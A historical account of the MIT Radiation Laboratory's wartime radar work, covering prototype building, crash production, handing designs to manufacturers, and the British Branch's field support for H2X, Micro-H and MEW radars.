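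This comparison probably makes the group look better than it was, since it leaves out the laboratory's workshops and offices and the companies that did much of the engineering. The price of equipment is also a poor measure of its value in war. But Loran shows that vertical organization could work well at MIT when a project had little in common with the others. Splitting its 73 people among several component divisions would have meant they had to consult more colleagues, probably with little benefit.

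### Project Cadillac: a radar that needed nearly everyone

Project Cadillac was the opposite case. Its purpose was to put a radar in an aircraft high above a fleet and send the picture by radio to the ships below. A ship's own radar cannot detect a low-flying aircraft beyond the horizon. If radio waves travelled in perfectly straight lines, the distance to the horizon in kilometres would be about

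d = 3.6 √h

where h is the height of the antenna in metres. An antenna 30 metres up on a mast has a horizon about 20 kilometres away, while one in an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of nearly 200. An attacker flying at 100 metres adds another 36 kilometres in either case, because it rises above the horizon before it gets there. At 500 kilometres an hour, it would give the ship less than seven minutes' warning on its own radar and about 28 minutes with the help of the aircraft. Real radar waves bend slightly around the earth, which usually increases both figures.

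The idea had begun in a component group, the indicator group, which was interested because the work involved taking a radar picture from one place and displaying it in another. Tape led two technical colleagues on the project, and they had the use of an aircraft and a radar for detecting ships. They built the radio link by modifying RCA equipment made for television-guided bombs. Flying at about 10,000 feet towards Cape Cod or Long Island, they sent the radar picture back to a receiving station on a hill near Boston.

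Tape made a 20-minute film of the results and took it to the Navy in Washington. The film got almost as far as the top naval staff, who turned the idea down because the ships' control rooms were already full of equipment. The laboratory then dropped the project, about a year after starting it. Three people had shown that the idea was possible, but they could not have built a version that could withstand carrier landings.

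The Navy came back in 1944 and asked for just such a system. Tape remembered Lloyd Berkner, who was in charge of the Navy's airborne electronics, coming to the laboratory around that summer, desperate for a defence against kamikaze attacks. The National Defense Research Committee dated the Navy's proposal to early 1944, which is more likely to be right. Organized kamikaze attacks did not begin until October, so they can't have been the original reason for the request, although they later made the work far more urgent.

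According to Tape, Ragnar Rollefson headed the new project. To detect aircraft as well as ships, his team needed a much more powerful transmitter than Tape's, and it had to fit in an aeroplane small enough to operate from a carrier. They also needed an antenna, a reliable radio link, and receivers and indicators that would fit into a crowded ship. These requirements affected each other; for example, a heavier transmitter left less of the aircraft's load for everything else.

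Cadillac drew on nine of the eleven divisions and took about 20 per cent of the technical staff's time. Three of the eleven were administrative, so at least one of those must have taken part. If "technical staff" means the laboratory's scientists and engineers, who numbered 1,189 at their peak, Cadillac would have taken the equivalent of about 240 people working full time, more than three times the size of the whole Loran group. The National Defense Research Committee called the Cadillac group the largest the laboratory ever assembled for one project.

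The mixed organization suited this well. The laboratory already had groups for every main component, and these groups had worked with system groups for several years. Rollefson could use their specialists without first recruiting a separate laboratory. In a purely vertical organization, he would have had to take people from teams that were finishing other radars, or hire beginners when few experienced people were left to hire.

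An antenna designer who worked on Cadillac still had less time for other radars, whether or not he changed groups. Any two of the nine divisions might also have had to agree on a change, and there were 36 such pairs. The Steering Committee could give one project this much help only because it was willing to let others wait. The laboratory could not have run many projects of Cadillac's size at once, because five would have taken all of its technical staff.

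The work went quickly for such a complicated project. When it began in March 1944, it was, in the committee's words, "only a dream". By the end of that year the staff had shown that it could work, and by August 1945 the Navy had one fully equipped carrier with a trained crew. The model shop had supplied all of the equipment. Japan surrendered before the crew could use it in battle.

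## Building prototypes in-house and handing designs to industry

A model shop down the street from the Radiation Laboratory built Project Cadillac's equipment, because no factory could have made it in time. By 1945 this was a familiar way to get a new radar into use. The practice developed because the laboratory's founders had badly underestimated how much work it takes to turn a working radar into one that a factory can make.

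A working prototype shows that a design can do its job. Its builders also run it, so they can adjust it or replace a part when it malfunctions. The laboratory and its model shop made crash-built sets by hand for combat users who could not wait, usually in batches of five to fifty. A production model comes off an assembly line in hundreds or thousands. Workers who have never seen a radar must be able to assemble it, spare parts must fit every set, and an ordinary crew must be able to keep it running.

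At first the laboratory's leaders expected to build a prototype, let the Army or Navy test it, and then give it to a manufacturer that would do the rest. The National Defense Research Committee wrote in 1946 that this had been possible in only very few cases. Most of those involved Western Electric, which could call on Bell Telephone Laboratories and many subcontractors.

### Why a copy did not perform like the original

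A manufacturer who copied a prototype's physical design could not count on getting the same performance. One reason is the short wavelength. If a part that carries microwaves is too long or too short by a distance Δ, the wave arrives out of step by an angle of

φ = 360° × Δ / λ

where λ is the wavelength. An error of one millimetre makes a difference of a quarter of a degree at 1.5 metres, which hardly matters. It makes a difference of 3.6 degrees at 10 centimetres and 12 degrees at 3 centimetres.

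Such errors could add up in the laboratory's 10-centimetre cables, where short brass stubs held the inner conductor in place. A stub that is closed at the far end causes no reflection if it is a quarter of a wavelength long, or 2.5 centimetres, because the wave that enters it returns in step with the wave in the cable. A stub cut 3 millimetres too short reflects about 1 per cent of the power, and four such stubs can reflect more than a tenth of it if their reflections reinforce each other. A machinist working from an ordinary drawing would not know that the length of a stub mattered more than the length of a bracket.

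Prototype builders also did things that weren't in the drawings. They could try several tubes and keep the best one, or retune a circuit just before a test. A factory has to use nearly all the tubes it receives, so its engineers need a circuit that works with mediocre tubes as well as good ones.

According to the National Defense Research Committee, the laboratory had to arrange for companies all over the country to make new tubes, insulating materials and waveguide fittings for its radars. It also had to get test equipment designed and manufactured, since none existed for microwaves and factories needed it to check whether their radars worked.

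### The model shop on Albany Street

The NDRC authorized a model shop in September 1941, under a contract separate from MIT's. The shop became the Research Construction Company, a subsidiary of Research Corporation, a foundation that held patents on an electrical process for cleaning factory smoke. *Research Corp, MIT Aided WWII Microwave Projects* (2012), the foundation's own history, notes that both Bush and Compton sat on the foundation's board, so the NDRC was again contracting with people its leaders knew well. The company worked on a "no-profit and no-loss" basis in a 20,000-square-foot building at 230 Albany Street in Cambridge.

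According to a secret memorandum of 29 January 1942, the shop was to build models of the laboratory's designs. Many would go to the armed forces for tests, and some would return to the laboratory for further development. If a design proved useful, a larger company would manufacture it. Research Corporation recalled that the shop began by making parts but soon concentrated on complete radars.

By the date of that memorandum the Signal Corps had already placed a much more ambitious order. In November 1941 the laboratory had parked its truck-mounted radar on Deer Island, beside the main channel into Boston Harbor, to test how well it tracked ships. After Pearl Harbor the officers who controlled the harbour entrance kept the experimental set running day and night. Other officers came to see it, and on 17 December the Signal Corps ordered fifty more, which it called the SCR-582.

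The shop had just opened. The National Defense Research Committee called the order "a terrific order for a struggling young model shop" and said the shop accepted it only after long consideration. The shop installed the first set at Boston Harbor in June 1942 and finished the rest by the end of the year, in time for five to go with American forces to North Africa.

Within a year of opening, the same company had grown from a model shop into a small factory. Its other urgent work in 1942 included building seventeen radars for long-range patrol aircraft, fourteen of them for Britain, which it delivered between August and December. It also worked with the laboratory to make the first fourteen timing units for Loran's transmitting stations.

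### Red tickets

The armed forces had no good way to buy a few radars of a new type quickly, for example when a commander needed ten sets within three months. Their research groups considered a job finished once they had demonstrated a device. Their purchasing agencies wanted standardized equipment that a factory could make in quantity, and objected to anything else.

The laboratory and the Research Construction Company filled this gap with the "red ticket" programme. When the Army or Navy urgently needed a new radar, the two organisations built a small number by hand while a manufacturer prepared to make it in quantity. For example, the laboratory built the prototype of the SM, a radar for directing fighters from an aircraft carrier, and installed it on the new USS *Lexington* in March 1943. General Electric's first production set followed five months later, in August.

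Between 1943 and 1945 these crash orders supplied the Army and Navy with more than $30 million worth of equipment. That was only about 2 per cent of the value of all the equipment made to the laboratory's designs, but it equalled 22 per cent of the money allotted to Division 14, a large expense for a research organization.

The National Defense Research Committee put the value of equipment supplied directly by the laboratory and the model shop at about $25 million by the end of August 1945. The higher figure of $30 million may include sets built by Division 14's other contractors. The committee credited the model shop with slightly less than half of its total, which is consistent with the $12 million that Research Corporation reported. The laboratory must have built the rest itself, in workshops that its researchers also needed for experiments.

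### The SCR-584, from a truck to a factory

Factories built all the SCR-584 anti-aircraft radars that the armed forces received. The prototype was the XT-1, the truck that DuBridge had approved in June 1941. Ivan Getting's group built it in an old hangar at MIT. By September they had mounted a 48-inch dish on an aircraft gun turret from General Electric, which could swing the dish quickly enough to follow an aeroplane.

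The truck went to Fort Hancock in New Jersey for its first tests in late November, about five months after DuBridge's decision. The attack on Pearl Harbor interrupted them, and the formal trials were held at Fort Monroe in Virginia in February 1942. There the Coast Artillery Board connected the XT-1 to Bell's T-10 director, an electronic computer that predicted where the aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

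The Board reported a "probable error" of 0.06 degrees and 20 yards from more than sixty tracking runs, meaning that half of the measurements were off by less than that and half by more. The guns then fired at targets towed behind aircraft, and sometimes needed only eight rounds to shoot down a target.

Accounts differ on how many sets the Army ordered. The usual figure is 1,256, ordered on 2 April 1942, which is twice the committee's figure of 628 sets from General Electric. The larger figure probably includes another 628 from Westinghouse, which shared the production. The Army eventually raised the total to nearly 2,000 and then cut it.

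The first production set arrived on 15 July 1943, more than fifteen months after the order. According to the National Defense Research Committee, it differed little from the XT-1 in its fundamentals, and nearly all the improvements were engineering changes that General Electric made in consultation with the laboratory. The physics had been settled by February 1942, so most of the delay must have come from engineering, finding parts and preparing the factories.

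The radar still needed a great deal of engineering. The Army wanted it to work with three types of gun director and to have a map-like screen so that a crew could find targets without a second radar. The designers replaced manual range tracking with automatic tracking, and a car manufacturer had to learn to make the precision mount for the antenna. Each change was sensible, but each gave General Electric more to do before it could deliver anything.

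Meanwhile, engineers used the XT-1 to try out ideas for the production model. They also used it to track new aircraft in high-speed dives, when pilots could not record the results and onboard instruments were unreliable, and to measure the speed of shells as they left the gun.

Once the factories were ready, they built the SCR-584 quickly. They had delivered about 1,400 sets by June 1944, or nearly 130 a month, and eventually made between 1,600 and 1,700, far more than any model shop could have built. But the SCR-584 did not see action until early 1944, at Anzio in Italy, about two years after the XT-1 had passed its trials.

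### Five early-warning radars

The microwave early-warning radar, or MEW, was one of Alvarez's ideas from 1942, and its history was almost the reverse. It was meant to detect aircraft up to about 200 miles away and show them clearly enough for controllers to direct fighters. Its antenna was a curved reflector 7.6 metres wide, fed by a row of 106 small radiating elements. The beam formula gives a width of 0.9 degrees for a reflector of that size at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, and the real beam was 0.8 degrees wide. The radar weighed 66 tonnes and needed eight trucks to move.

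General Electric received an order for 100 sets in the summer of 1943 but did not expect to deliver any before early 1945. The laboratory agreed to build five by hand in the meantime. The first reached the south coast of England in January 1944, five months before the invasion of France.

The laboratory rushed to build five sets to fill the gap until General Electric's production models arrived. Germany and Japan surrendered before the General Electric sets could be used in combat, so the laboratory's five were the only ones that served in the war. Ordering 100 sets was still reasonable, because nobody in 1943 could have known when the war would end. But if the laboratory had relied on that order alone, nearly two years of development would have contributed nothing to the war.

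Crash production was most valuable when a few sets could make a difference. Five MEWs could help direct aircraft over a large part of western Europe, but the same approach would not have worked for anti-aircraft guns, because every battery needed its own SCR-584.

### How long a factory took

The table shows how long five of the laboratory's radars took to go from an order, or a decision on a design, to the first set.

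| Radar | Builder | Ordered or decided | First set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG, for ships | Raytheon | June 1941 | April 1942 | 10 months |
| SCR-582, for harbours | Research Construction Company | December 1941 | June 1942 | 6 months |
| ASG, for patrol aircraft | Philco | February 1942 | October 1942 | 8 months |
| SCR-584, for anti-aircraft guns | General Electric and Westinghouse | April 1942 | July 1943 | 15 months |
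| MEW, for early warning | General Electric | Summer 1943 | Early 1945 (expected) | About 18 months |

Building sets by hand was the fastest method, but Philco was nearly as fast with the ASG, a radar for airships and patrol aircraft. Navy officers and laboratory staff agreed on its main features on 17 February 1942. They decided to base it on a lightweight pulser that another company, Stromberg-Carlson, was already preparing to make, so Philco did not have to wait for a new one.

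Philco's engineers then worked out the design with the laboratory's engineers. The company had a trial set in July and its first production set in late October, and it had delivered 4,141 sets by March 1944. The National Defense Research Committee put the time to full-scale production at nine months, called it an "extraordinary achievement", and said it had set the standard for later work with industry.

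Philco also prepared its factory thoroughly. *Scientists Against Time*, OSRD's official history (Baxter, 1968), describes long continuous assembly lines and several hundred instruments for testing the sets. The finished ASG weighed only 300 pounds, which also helped. The SCR-584 was larger and more complicated, with a moving mount and connections to gun directors, so General Electric was not necessarily slower at comparable work.

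### Finding manufacturers and teaching them

The large radio companies were full of war orders, so the laboratory set up a transition office, attached to the director's office, to search the country for other firms with useful skills. The office kept a list of factories, with notes on how busy each one was and what engineers and machinery it had. A group that needed a new part could consult the list instead of asking the few companies it already knew.

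Manufacturers did not need experience with radar to make parts for it. A lock manufacturer began producing waveguide parts for wavelengths of 3 and 10 centimetres. The company presumably knew how to cut small metal shapes precisely and in large numbers, as waveguide fittings required.

The Army or Navy first had to clear the company for secret work and agree that it was a suitable supplier. The company's engineers then came to MIT to study the part, and the laboratory gave them drawings, reports and specifications. Because drawings alone could not show which features were critical, the staff also explained, where necessary, how the part fitted into the rest of the radar.

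The company's engineers then made their own drawings to suit their machines and methods, and the laboratory's engineers checked them. The company built and tested samples before setting up a production line. To help start production, the laboratory often arranged a small "educational" order before the large military one. It also helped with special tools and sometimes with new packing methods. Some laboratory groups kept testing the finished parts for as long as the company made them.

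For a complete radar, the laboratory, the main contractor and the Army or Navy usually formed a joint committee to settle the design, the schedule and the choice of subcontractors. Sometimes the laboratory sent a prototype to the factory, and laboratory staff visited while the company redesigned it, much as two staff members had done at Bell in 1941. In other cases the manufacturer's engineers spent weeks or months at MIT and helped build the prototype.

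According to Baxter, Philco started the practice of sending engineers to MIT to work on prototypes in January 1943, and other companies increasingly followed. This let engineers who knew what their factories could make object to awkward parts before anyone had built them. Under the original plan, they would have seen the design only when it was finished, and changing it then would have meant testing it again.

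By June 1943 manufacturers had delivered nearly 6,000 radars of the laboratory's design. They had orders for another 22,000 and were making more than 2,000 a month. The laboratory was by then dealing with over a hundred industrial contractors. Counting their subcontractors and suppliers, hundreds of firms were involved.

### Was the laboratory doing industry's work?

When the Microwave Committee debated expansion in early 1942, some of its industrial members argued that industry should do the engineering. Experience over the next three years gave both sides some support. Western Electric and Bell took designs through to full production, but the new manufacturers could hardly have made microwave parts without help from the people who had designed them.

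The laboratory also left all full-scale production to industry. Manufacturers received nearly all of the money that the armed forces spent on its designs, so it created far more business for them than it took away. They probably did not want some of the work that the laboratory did itself. A company preparing to make a hundred early-warning radars had little reason to interrupt that work and build five by hand.

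The complaint is more convincing as a warning about the laboratory than as a defence of industry's territory, because a research organization that builds equipment, trains suppliers and inspects their products has less time for research. Baxter reported that some members of the NDRC thought the laboratory had become too large to be efficient and wanted to divide it among several universities. The NDRC rejected this idea but gave about twenty smaller contracts to other institutions, mostly for theory and basic research. The laboratory assigned a staff member to each as a liaison.

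Dividing the laboratory might have protected research, but it would have made manufacturing harder. A company making a complete radar would have had to consult one university about the receiver and another about the antenna, and the universities would have had to agree before the company could change anything.

### The cost in reliability and scientists' time

The best direct comparison suggests that hand-built radars broke down less often than factory models, even though nobody had time to test them fully. The Army unit that flew the ten converted B-18 bombers also received aircraft with the SCR-517, the first factory-made microwave radar for patrols. By July 1943 the unit had flown 1,189 missions without a radar failure, 323 of them with the laboratory's sets. The National Defense Research Committee said that the hand-built sets had completed a higher percentage of their missions successfully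 than the SCR-517s.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the factory. The SCR-517 was an early model, adapted from a night-fighter radar. The laboratory had supplied the B-18s with spare parts and a truck equipped for testing and repairs, and two of its staff operated the radar on at least one early flight. The laboratory's sets were probably reliable partly because they received so much expert attention, which was possible for ten aircraft but not for thousands.

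The main drawback of crash production was therefore that it took up the time of people who understood the equipment. Nobody seems to have recorded how many hours they spent on it, but spending gives a rough idea. If the laboratory built about $13 million worth of equipment itself and received 80 per cent of the $141 million allotted to Division 14, crash production took roughly 12 per cent of its funds. Much of that would have paid for materials and technicians, so the share of scientists' time may have been smaller.

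Helping manufacturers probably took more of the scientists' time. The laboratory spent a growing share of its effort on production problems in 1942, and the committee described 1943 as primarily a year of engineering and production. In the last two years, researchers generally worked on a radar from its first design through manufacture and into use. A physicist who had finished a receiver might have to delay the next one to explain to a company in another state why its copies did not work.

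Sets built in a rush often left Cambridge before anyone had tested them systematically or written proper instructions, so some of their designers and builders had to go along to install them and work out how to use them.

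## Field staff and the British Branch at Malvern

A designer who travelled with a hand-built radar could keep it running and find out how crews used it. Armed forces officers working at MIT and, from 1943, the laboratory's branch in England also linked the laboratory with its users.

A liaison officer belonged to the Army or Navy but had a desk at the laboratory. He knew what his service wanted, though he was as far from the fighting as the physicists were. A travelling scientist belonged to the laboratory and went out with a particular piece of equipment. He could watch it in use, but he had few tools, and he took much of what he learned about a unit home with him. A field laboratory stayed near the users and had its own director, workshop and stores, so it could rebuild equipment as well as report on it.

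### Officers at MIT

The Navy opened a liaison office at the laboratory in 1941 with a single officer. The office eventually had about thirty permanent officers, and another thirty or forty project engineers worked there temporarily. The Signal Corps soon opened an office too, and the Army Air Forces added a third when they took charge of their own radar development. The offices handled formal business between the services and the laboratory, and the National Defense Research Committee also valued them for arranging visits and informal talks.

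In early 1945 about fifty officers a day came to MIT for meetings. Up to 150 more were there on long stays, to train or to help with a project. With the Navy's thirty permanent officers, that made about 230 on a busy day, or roughly one for every five of the laboratory's scientists and engineers. The Army and Navy also ran flight units to test the laboratory's equipment. By the end of the war the Navy's unit had 35 aircraft and 138 people, and the Army's had 60 aircraft and 166 people.

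With so many officers in the building, the laboratory's staff almost certainly knew what the services were asking for, but they knew less about what happened to a radar after delivery. Louis Ridenour, who had led the early work on anti-aircraft radar, later admitted that technical people like him had tended "to overemphasize the importance of gadgetry" and to ignore how crews used the equipment.

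### Scientists on the road

Kenneth Bainbridge reached Britain in March 1941 to study British radar, less than three weeks after the American scientific mission in London opened. He was impressed by the quality of the work, how freely the British shared it, and how urgently their forces needed better sets. Other members of the laboratory later served at the London office, which became part of OSRD. Frank Lewis served there from May 1941 and David Langmuir from September 1942, with Guyford Stever joining Langmuir for the first half of 1943. The office collected British reports for Cambridge and helped visiting Americans find the right people.

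Some of the laboratory's staff travelled to install equipment. In late 1942 a small party took special radar to the Panama Canal Zone to improve its air defences. One man supervised the first Loran stations on the coasts of Newfoundland and Greenland. Another toured every Pacific base that had an SCR-584 anti-aircraft radar, and followed one of the sets ashore on Luzon a few hours after the first troops. Over three years, hundreds of people from the laboratory went overseas.

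The National Defense Research Committee thought these small missions extremely effective. The missions suited a single set or a short job, but by 1943 the laboratory was sending Britain a growing number of crash-built radars, and the staff who went with them needed somewhere to repair the equipment.

Secrecy was another reason to have a permanent group in Britain. Information about German radar and jamming was so secret that it was hard to send across the Atlantic. In Britain, the staff of an air force headquarters could simply talk to a scientist, often before anyone had written a report.

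### A division of the laboratory in England

In the spring of 1943 Karl Compton led a mission to Britain to discuss cooperation on radar. The mission recommended that the United States set up a radar laboratory at Great Malvern, beside TRE, and a separate group to work on jamming. Both would cooperate closely with the British but remain independent. The National Defense Research Committee recalled that the branch began more narrowly, as a proposal to send a few people to help the British with a more accurate bombing system. Helping with that system was one of the branch's first jobs.

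Louis Turner went to Britain for the laboratory in August and agreed on terms with A. P. Rowe, the head of TRE. The branch's director would have complete authority over his American staff, and the needs of American forces in Europe would come first. On 9 September DuBridge asked OSRD to approve the branch as a regular division of the laboratory, with its director reporting to him.

Lauriston Marshall, the branch's first director, arrived in England on 20 September. The NDRC approved the branch on 1 October, and Compton's office settled its finances ten days later. The laboratory had again started work before the paperwork was complete. The permanent branch came two and a half years after Bainbridge's visit but only about six months after Compton's mission.

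The terms gave Marshall a good deal of freedom. He could move an engineer from one airfield to another without asking Cambridge, where nobody could judge which airfield needed the engineer more. As a division head reporting to DuBridge, he could also ask the rest of the laboratory for help without going through OSRD or the Army.

Marshall spent much of his time at the OSRD office in London, while his business manager, Theodore Anderson, ran Malvern from day to day. In February 1944 John Trump, who had been secretary of the NDRC's Division 14, took over with instructions to reorganize and expand the branch. He kept his staff working through British holidays, partly because he considered holidays "immoral, at least for Americans". He stayed until the end of April 1945.

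The branch eventually occupied six brick huts with corrugated iron roofs, with 7,300 square feet for laboratories, offices, a machine shop and a stockroom. It had three systems divisions (airborne radar, ground radar and navigation) and one components division. The branch was small and could leave most component development to the main laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### How many people were in the field

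In July 1944 the branch had 99 people: 78 from the laboratory, 11 from manufacturers and 10 British employees supplied by TRE. Guerlac wrote that most of the staff were "perpetually in the field", at air bases in Britain and on the Continent. He also wrote that those who stayed at Malvern made up between half and two-thirds of the total, which seems to contradict the first statement.

Both statements can be true if "staff" has the laboratory's usual meaning of scientists and engineers. Between 50 and 66 people would have been at Malvern, including secretaries, administrators and shop workers, and between 33 and 49 would have been away. If the branch had about 60 scientists and engineers, even 33 would be a majority of them. The National Defense Research Committee wrote of a hundred men in the field, but it was comparing everyone overseas with the people in Cambridge. If "in the field" means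 away from Malvern, between a third and a half of the branch was in the field.

The committee estimated that each person overseas kept three to five people in Cambridge busy designing, building and shipping what the field groups asked for. A hundred people abroad would have occupied another 300 to 500 at home, or 10 to 17 per cent of the committee's round figure of 3,000. Field engineers could go to whichever specialists a problem required, such as the antenna specialists for an antenna problem, rather than to a dedicated support staff.

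Each main field group held a weekly conference with Cambridge by teletype, a machine that sends typed messages over a long-distance line. The conferences lasted one to three hours, long enough to debate a problem and settle it in one session. Between conferences, they sent urgent messages by cable. In some cases equipment reached the field less than a week after the request.

None of this followed the Army's normal channels, in which a complaint would have gone up through one command and down through another. The Army knew this but still provided most of the communications and transport. Civilians sometimes caused confusion by failing to consult the right officers, but the National Defense Research Committee considered this a minor problem compared with the benefit of quick help. Pentagon officials read the teletype conferences avidly because they often gave the fastest and fullest news of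 how radar was performing.

### H2X in the winter of 1943–44

The branch's largest early job was H2X, a 3-centimetre radar that gave bomber crews a rough map of the ground beneath the clouds. Water reflects little of the pulse back to the aircraft, open country reflects more, and buildings reflect the most, so a coastline or a city stands out on the screen.

The American Eighth Air Force, based in England, had planned to bomb by daylight with optical sights, but northern Europe was often too cloudy. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, dates the Eighth's first radar bombing mission to the end of September 1943. The crews must have used British radar, because the first American sets did not arrive until early October.

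Those sets came in twelve B-17 bombers, which flew to Alconbury in eastern England. The laboratory had built the radars by hand and in a hurry, so it sent two staff members with them to keep them working. Each bomber led a formation as its pathfinder, and the other crews dropped their bombs when it did, so one broken radar could spoil the whole formation's aim.

On 3 November nine pathfinders led an attack on the docks at Wilhelmshaven, which eight earlier missions using optical sights had missed. Weather forecasts that month did not justify a single visual attack on Germany, but the Eighth Air Force attacked German targets nine times. By the end of the year the original twelve aircraft were leading 90 per cent of American bombing missions.

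H2X took up about half of the branch's effort that winter. Besides keeping the sets running, the staff had to deal with the crews' trouble interpreting the picture. By the beam formula, a 0.75-metre dish at 3 centimetres produces a beam 2.8 degrees wide. At 20 kilometres the beam is almost a kilometre across, so two factories closer together than that merge into one bright patch. The operator had to recognize a town from a blurred shape that changed as he approached.

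The British Branch built a trainer, on which operators could practise on the ground, and a prototype camera to photograph the radar screen, so that instructors could check after a flight what the screen had shown. As factory-made sets arrived in large numbers, the branch also helped set up repair bases and work out how to test and maintain the equipment.

H2X remained inaccurate. Half of the bombs fell more than about two miles from the target. A circle of that radius covers over 12 square miles, about the size of a city. According to the National Defense Research Committee, the crews liked their bombing radars mainly as navigation aids.

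### More accurate bombing with equipment at hand

To hit a factory or a rail yard through cloud, the air forces needed to measure distance instead of relying on the radar picture. Timing a radio signal gives the distance to within a few metres, however far away the aircraft is, but a beam widens as it travels. Even a 1-degree beam is more than 5 kilometres across at a distance of 300 kilometres.

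The British bombing system Oboe used two ground stations in England, which measured their distances to an aircraft by sending pulses that a beacon on board answered. One station guided the pilot along an arc that passed over the target, and the other signalled when to release the bombs. The branch worked with TRE on a microwave version. It supervised its installation in American B-26 and A-20 bombers, trained eighteen crews and maintained the sets until the summer of 1944, when the air force could do so itself.

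During operations, field staff found that Oboe needed a more powerful transmitter to work consistently. The branch proposed converting an existing radar, the SCR-584. Cambridge, where staff knew that radar best, designed and shipped special kits, and the laboratory and its branch urgently modified eight sets. The weekly conferences and the workshops at both sites helped this work.

In the spring of 1944 the Eighth Air Force wanted similar accuracy against smaller targets. The branch put together a system called Micro-H, in which the bomber's own H2X radar sent pulses to two beacons on the ground. The delay before each reply gave the crew their distance from that beacon, which placed the aircraft on a circle around it. The two circles crossed at two points, and the crew could normally tell which point was their position because they knew which side of the beacons they were on.

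Micro-H used equipment already in Europe and required no changes to aircraft that carried H2X. Laboratory staff in Cambridge could have designed such a system, but they would have learned more slowly which beacons were available, which aircraft had H2X and how soon the Eighth Air Force needed the system.

### Directing fighters, and the base in Paris

The field staff also found new uses for the laboratory's ground radars. Two staff members, Milton Chaffee and A. G. Bagg, toured the British stations that directed fighters and concluded that the MEW, the early-warning radar, should guide Allied aircraft on attacks as well as warn of German ones. The branch had the first of the laboratory's hand-built sets ready at Start Point in Devon in late March 1944.

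Trainees had already used the radar on 20 March, before it had its own communications, to track a formation 270 kilometres out over the Atlantic. They telephoned a nearby station, which learned that the aircraft were fourteen lost B-17s preparing to ditch with 140 men aboard. The station directed them home.

The MEW radar in Devon was fixed and could not follow an army across France, so in the first half of May, Ninth Air Force personnel and branch staff rebuilt another MEW to travel in seventeen vehicles. It landed in Normandy six days after the invasion.

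The SCR-584 radar could guide individual aircraft. A controller who knew a target's distance and direction could track a fighter-bomber on the radar and radio the pilot directions to the target. The branch demonstrated this near Malvern on 25 June 1944. Officers standing by a loudspeaker heard a controller count down, and at zero the leading Typhoon fighter-bomber turned and dived straight at them. The first set modified for this purpose reached Normandy on 9 July.

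That October, clouds and rain grounded most Allied fighters while German tanks were driving back part of General Patton's force. Radar controllers guided in two squadrons of volunteers, who destroyed at least six tanks and forced the rest to retreat. Commanders of the Ninth Air Force said that civilian experts had doubled the effectiveness of their units. Nobody compared these units with similar ones that had no experts, so the claim is hard to test, but it came from people who had to rely on the equipment.

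In September 1944 the branch opened an Advanced Service Base in Paris, in the factory of a French radio company. Ray Herb, one of the laboratory's first recruits, ran it. The base began with a few tools and a small stockroom, and in early 1945 five transport aircraft brought machine tools and mechanics from England. Development and testing stayed at Malvern, while the Paris base repaired equipment for units on the Continent and served as headquarters for the people working with those units. The Army's liquor ration helped the staff through a severe winter in unheated hotel rooms.

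### Bowles's objection

Edward Bowles had helped found the laboratory and had advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on radar since April 1942. He did not think a field laboratory was the best way to help commanders. In September 1944 he wrote privately that he expected the branch's people to be "unable to go beyond the bounds of technical comprehension" when they dealt with operational problems, meaning that they would know why a radar failed but not whether the commander was using it for the right purpose.

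He preferred small groups of advisory specialists at air force headquarters. They would study a commander's needs first, then send for experts to deal with them, whereas a field laboratory might look for uses for the equipment and skills it already had. The advisers would also know the commander's plans and could speak to him directly.

Bowles was defending his own organization, but his objection was reasonable, and Ridenour had made much the same criticism of technical people in general. But the branch's record since the spring was evidence against the objection. Chaffee and Bagg had studied how controllers worked before deciding how to use the MEW, and Micro-H met a need that came from the air force. Advisers at headquarters also had no machine shop, so if they recommended a modified SCR-584, they would still have needed someone to modify it.

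The two approaches had been overlapping for months. In the spring of 1944, Bowles had helped set up an advisory specialist group under General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic air forces in Europe, and a member of the laboratory joined it. The National Defense Research Committee wrote that this greatly improved cooperation by giving the scientists a semi-official position. It did not mention that Bowles's advisers and the branch sometimes had the same responsibilities, which may have left officers unsure whom to ask about radar problems.

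In November 1944 Trump took over from Ridenour as the senior radar member of the advisory group while remaining director of the branch. He now both advised the air force's commanders and controlled the laboratory's people in Europe, which ended the competition. Ridenour went with Bowles to study needs in the Pacific. The arrangement gave Bowles his access to commanders and kept the field laboratory, but it depended heavily on Trump doing both jobs.

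In the same month that Bowles wrote his criticism, Spaatz told General Henry Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, that the branch's help was one of the most important reasons for their success. Trump found more support for sending scientists into the field in April 1945, when he interviewed captured leaders of the radar programme at Telefunken, a German company. They told him that German scientists and engineers could hardly ever accompany radar into a combat area. He believed this had seriously harmed Germany, although after running a field laboratory for fourteen months he was probably inclined to think so.

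### Neighbours at Malvern

The branch was less successful at working with TRE. Its founders had chosen Malvern so that the two could collaborate closely, but Guerlac wrote that each laboratory was "predominantly absorbed in its own problems". They exchanged useful information, and TRE let the branch use its airfield at Defford and sometimes bought it supplies that were not on open sale. But after their early work on Oboe, they apparently did less together than either had planned.

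This contrasts with the National Defense Research Committee's account, in which British and American scientists were always fully in touch with each other's work. The committee was describing the whole exchange of visitors, reports and equipment, which was certainly large. The terms of August 1943 also made a looser relationship likely at Malvern, because they gave American forces priority in using the branch. As the Eighth and Ninth Air Forces asked for more help, the branch's engineers spent more time at American bases and had less for British projects.

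Living near its users gave the branch a better idea of what they still needed. When the Allies advanced quickly through France in the summer of 1944, many people in Cambridge thought they could soon reduce their support for Europe and turn to the Pacific. Ridenour came back that autumn and strongly opposed the reduction. In December the Germans attacked in the Ardennes, and the laboratory had to concentrate on Europe again. Controllers used radar to direct aircraft through the fog and to keep them from attacking retreating Allied columns.

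### The radar in crates on Saipan

The laboratory had much less influence in the Pacific. Commanders in Europe urgently wanted the fourth of its five hand-built MEWs, but Arnold sent it to Saipan, an island from which B-29 bombers were to attack Japan. Nobody on Saipan was in a hurry to install it. (The National Defense Research Committee wrote that all five sets went to Europe, which must be a mistake.)

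"Iwo Jima", a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that Haywood Hansell, who commanded the B-29s, and Willis Hale of the Seventh Air Force wanted to save the radar for Iwo Jima, which American forces had not yet captured. The Navy, which had the final decision in that part of the Pacific, thought the existing defences reasonably adequate and wanted its workers for other projects. The radar therefore sat in crates at a supply dump for months.

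Japanese aircraft raided Saipan twice on 27 November 1944 and destroyed four B-29s. The existing radar had not detected the second group of raiders. On 3 December Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded American forces in the region, gave the MEW the highest priority. Navy construction crews then cut a track up Mount Tapochau and blasted off its peak to make a site. The radar was fully working on 3 January 1945, the day after the last Japanese bomb fell on the island.

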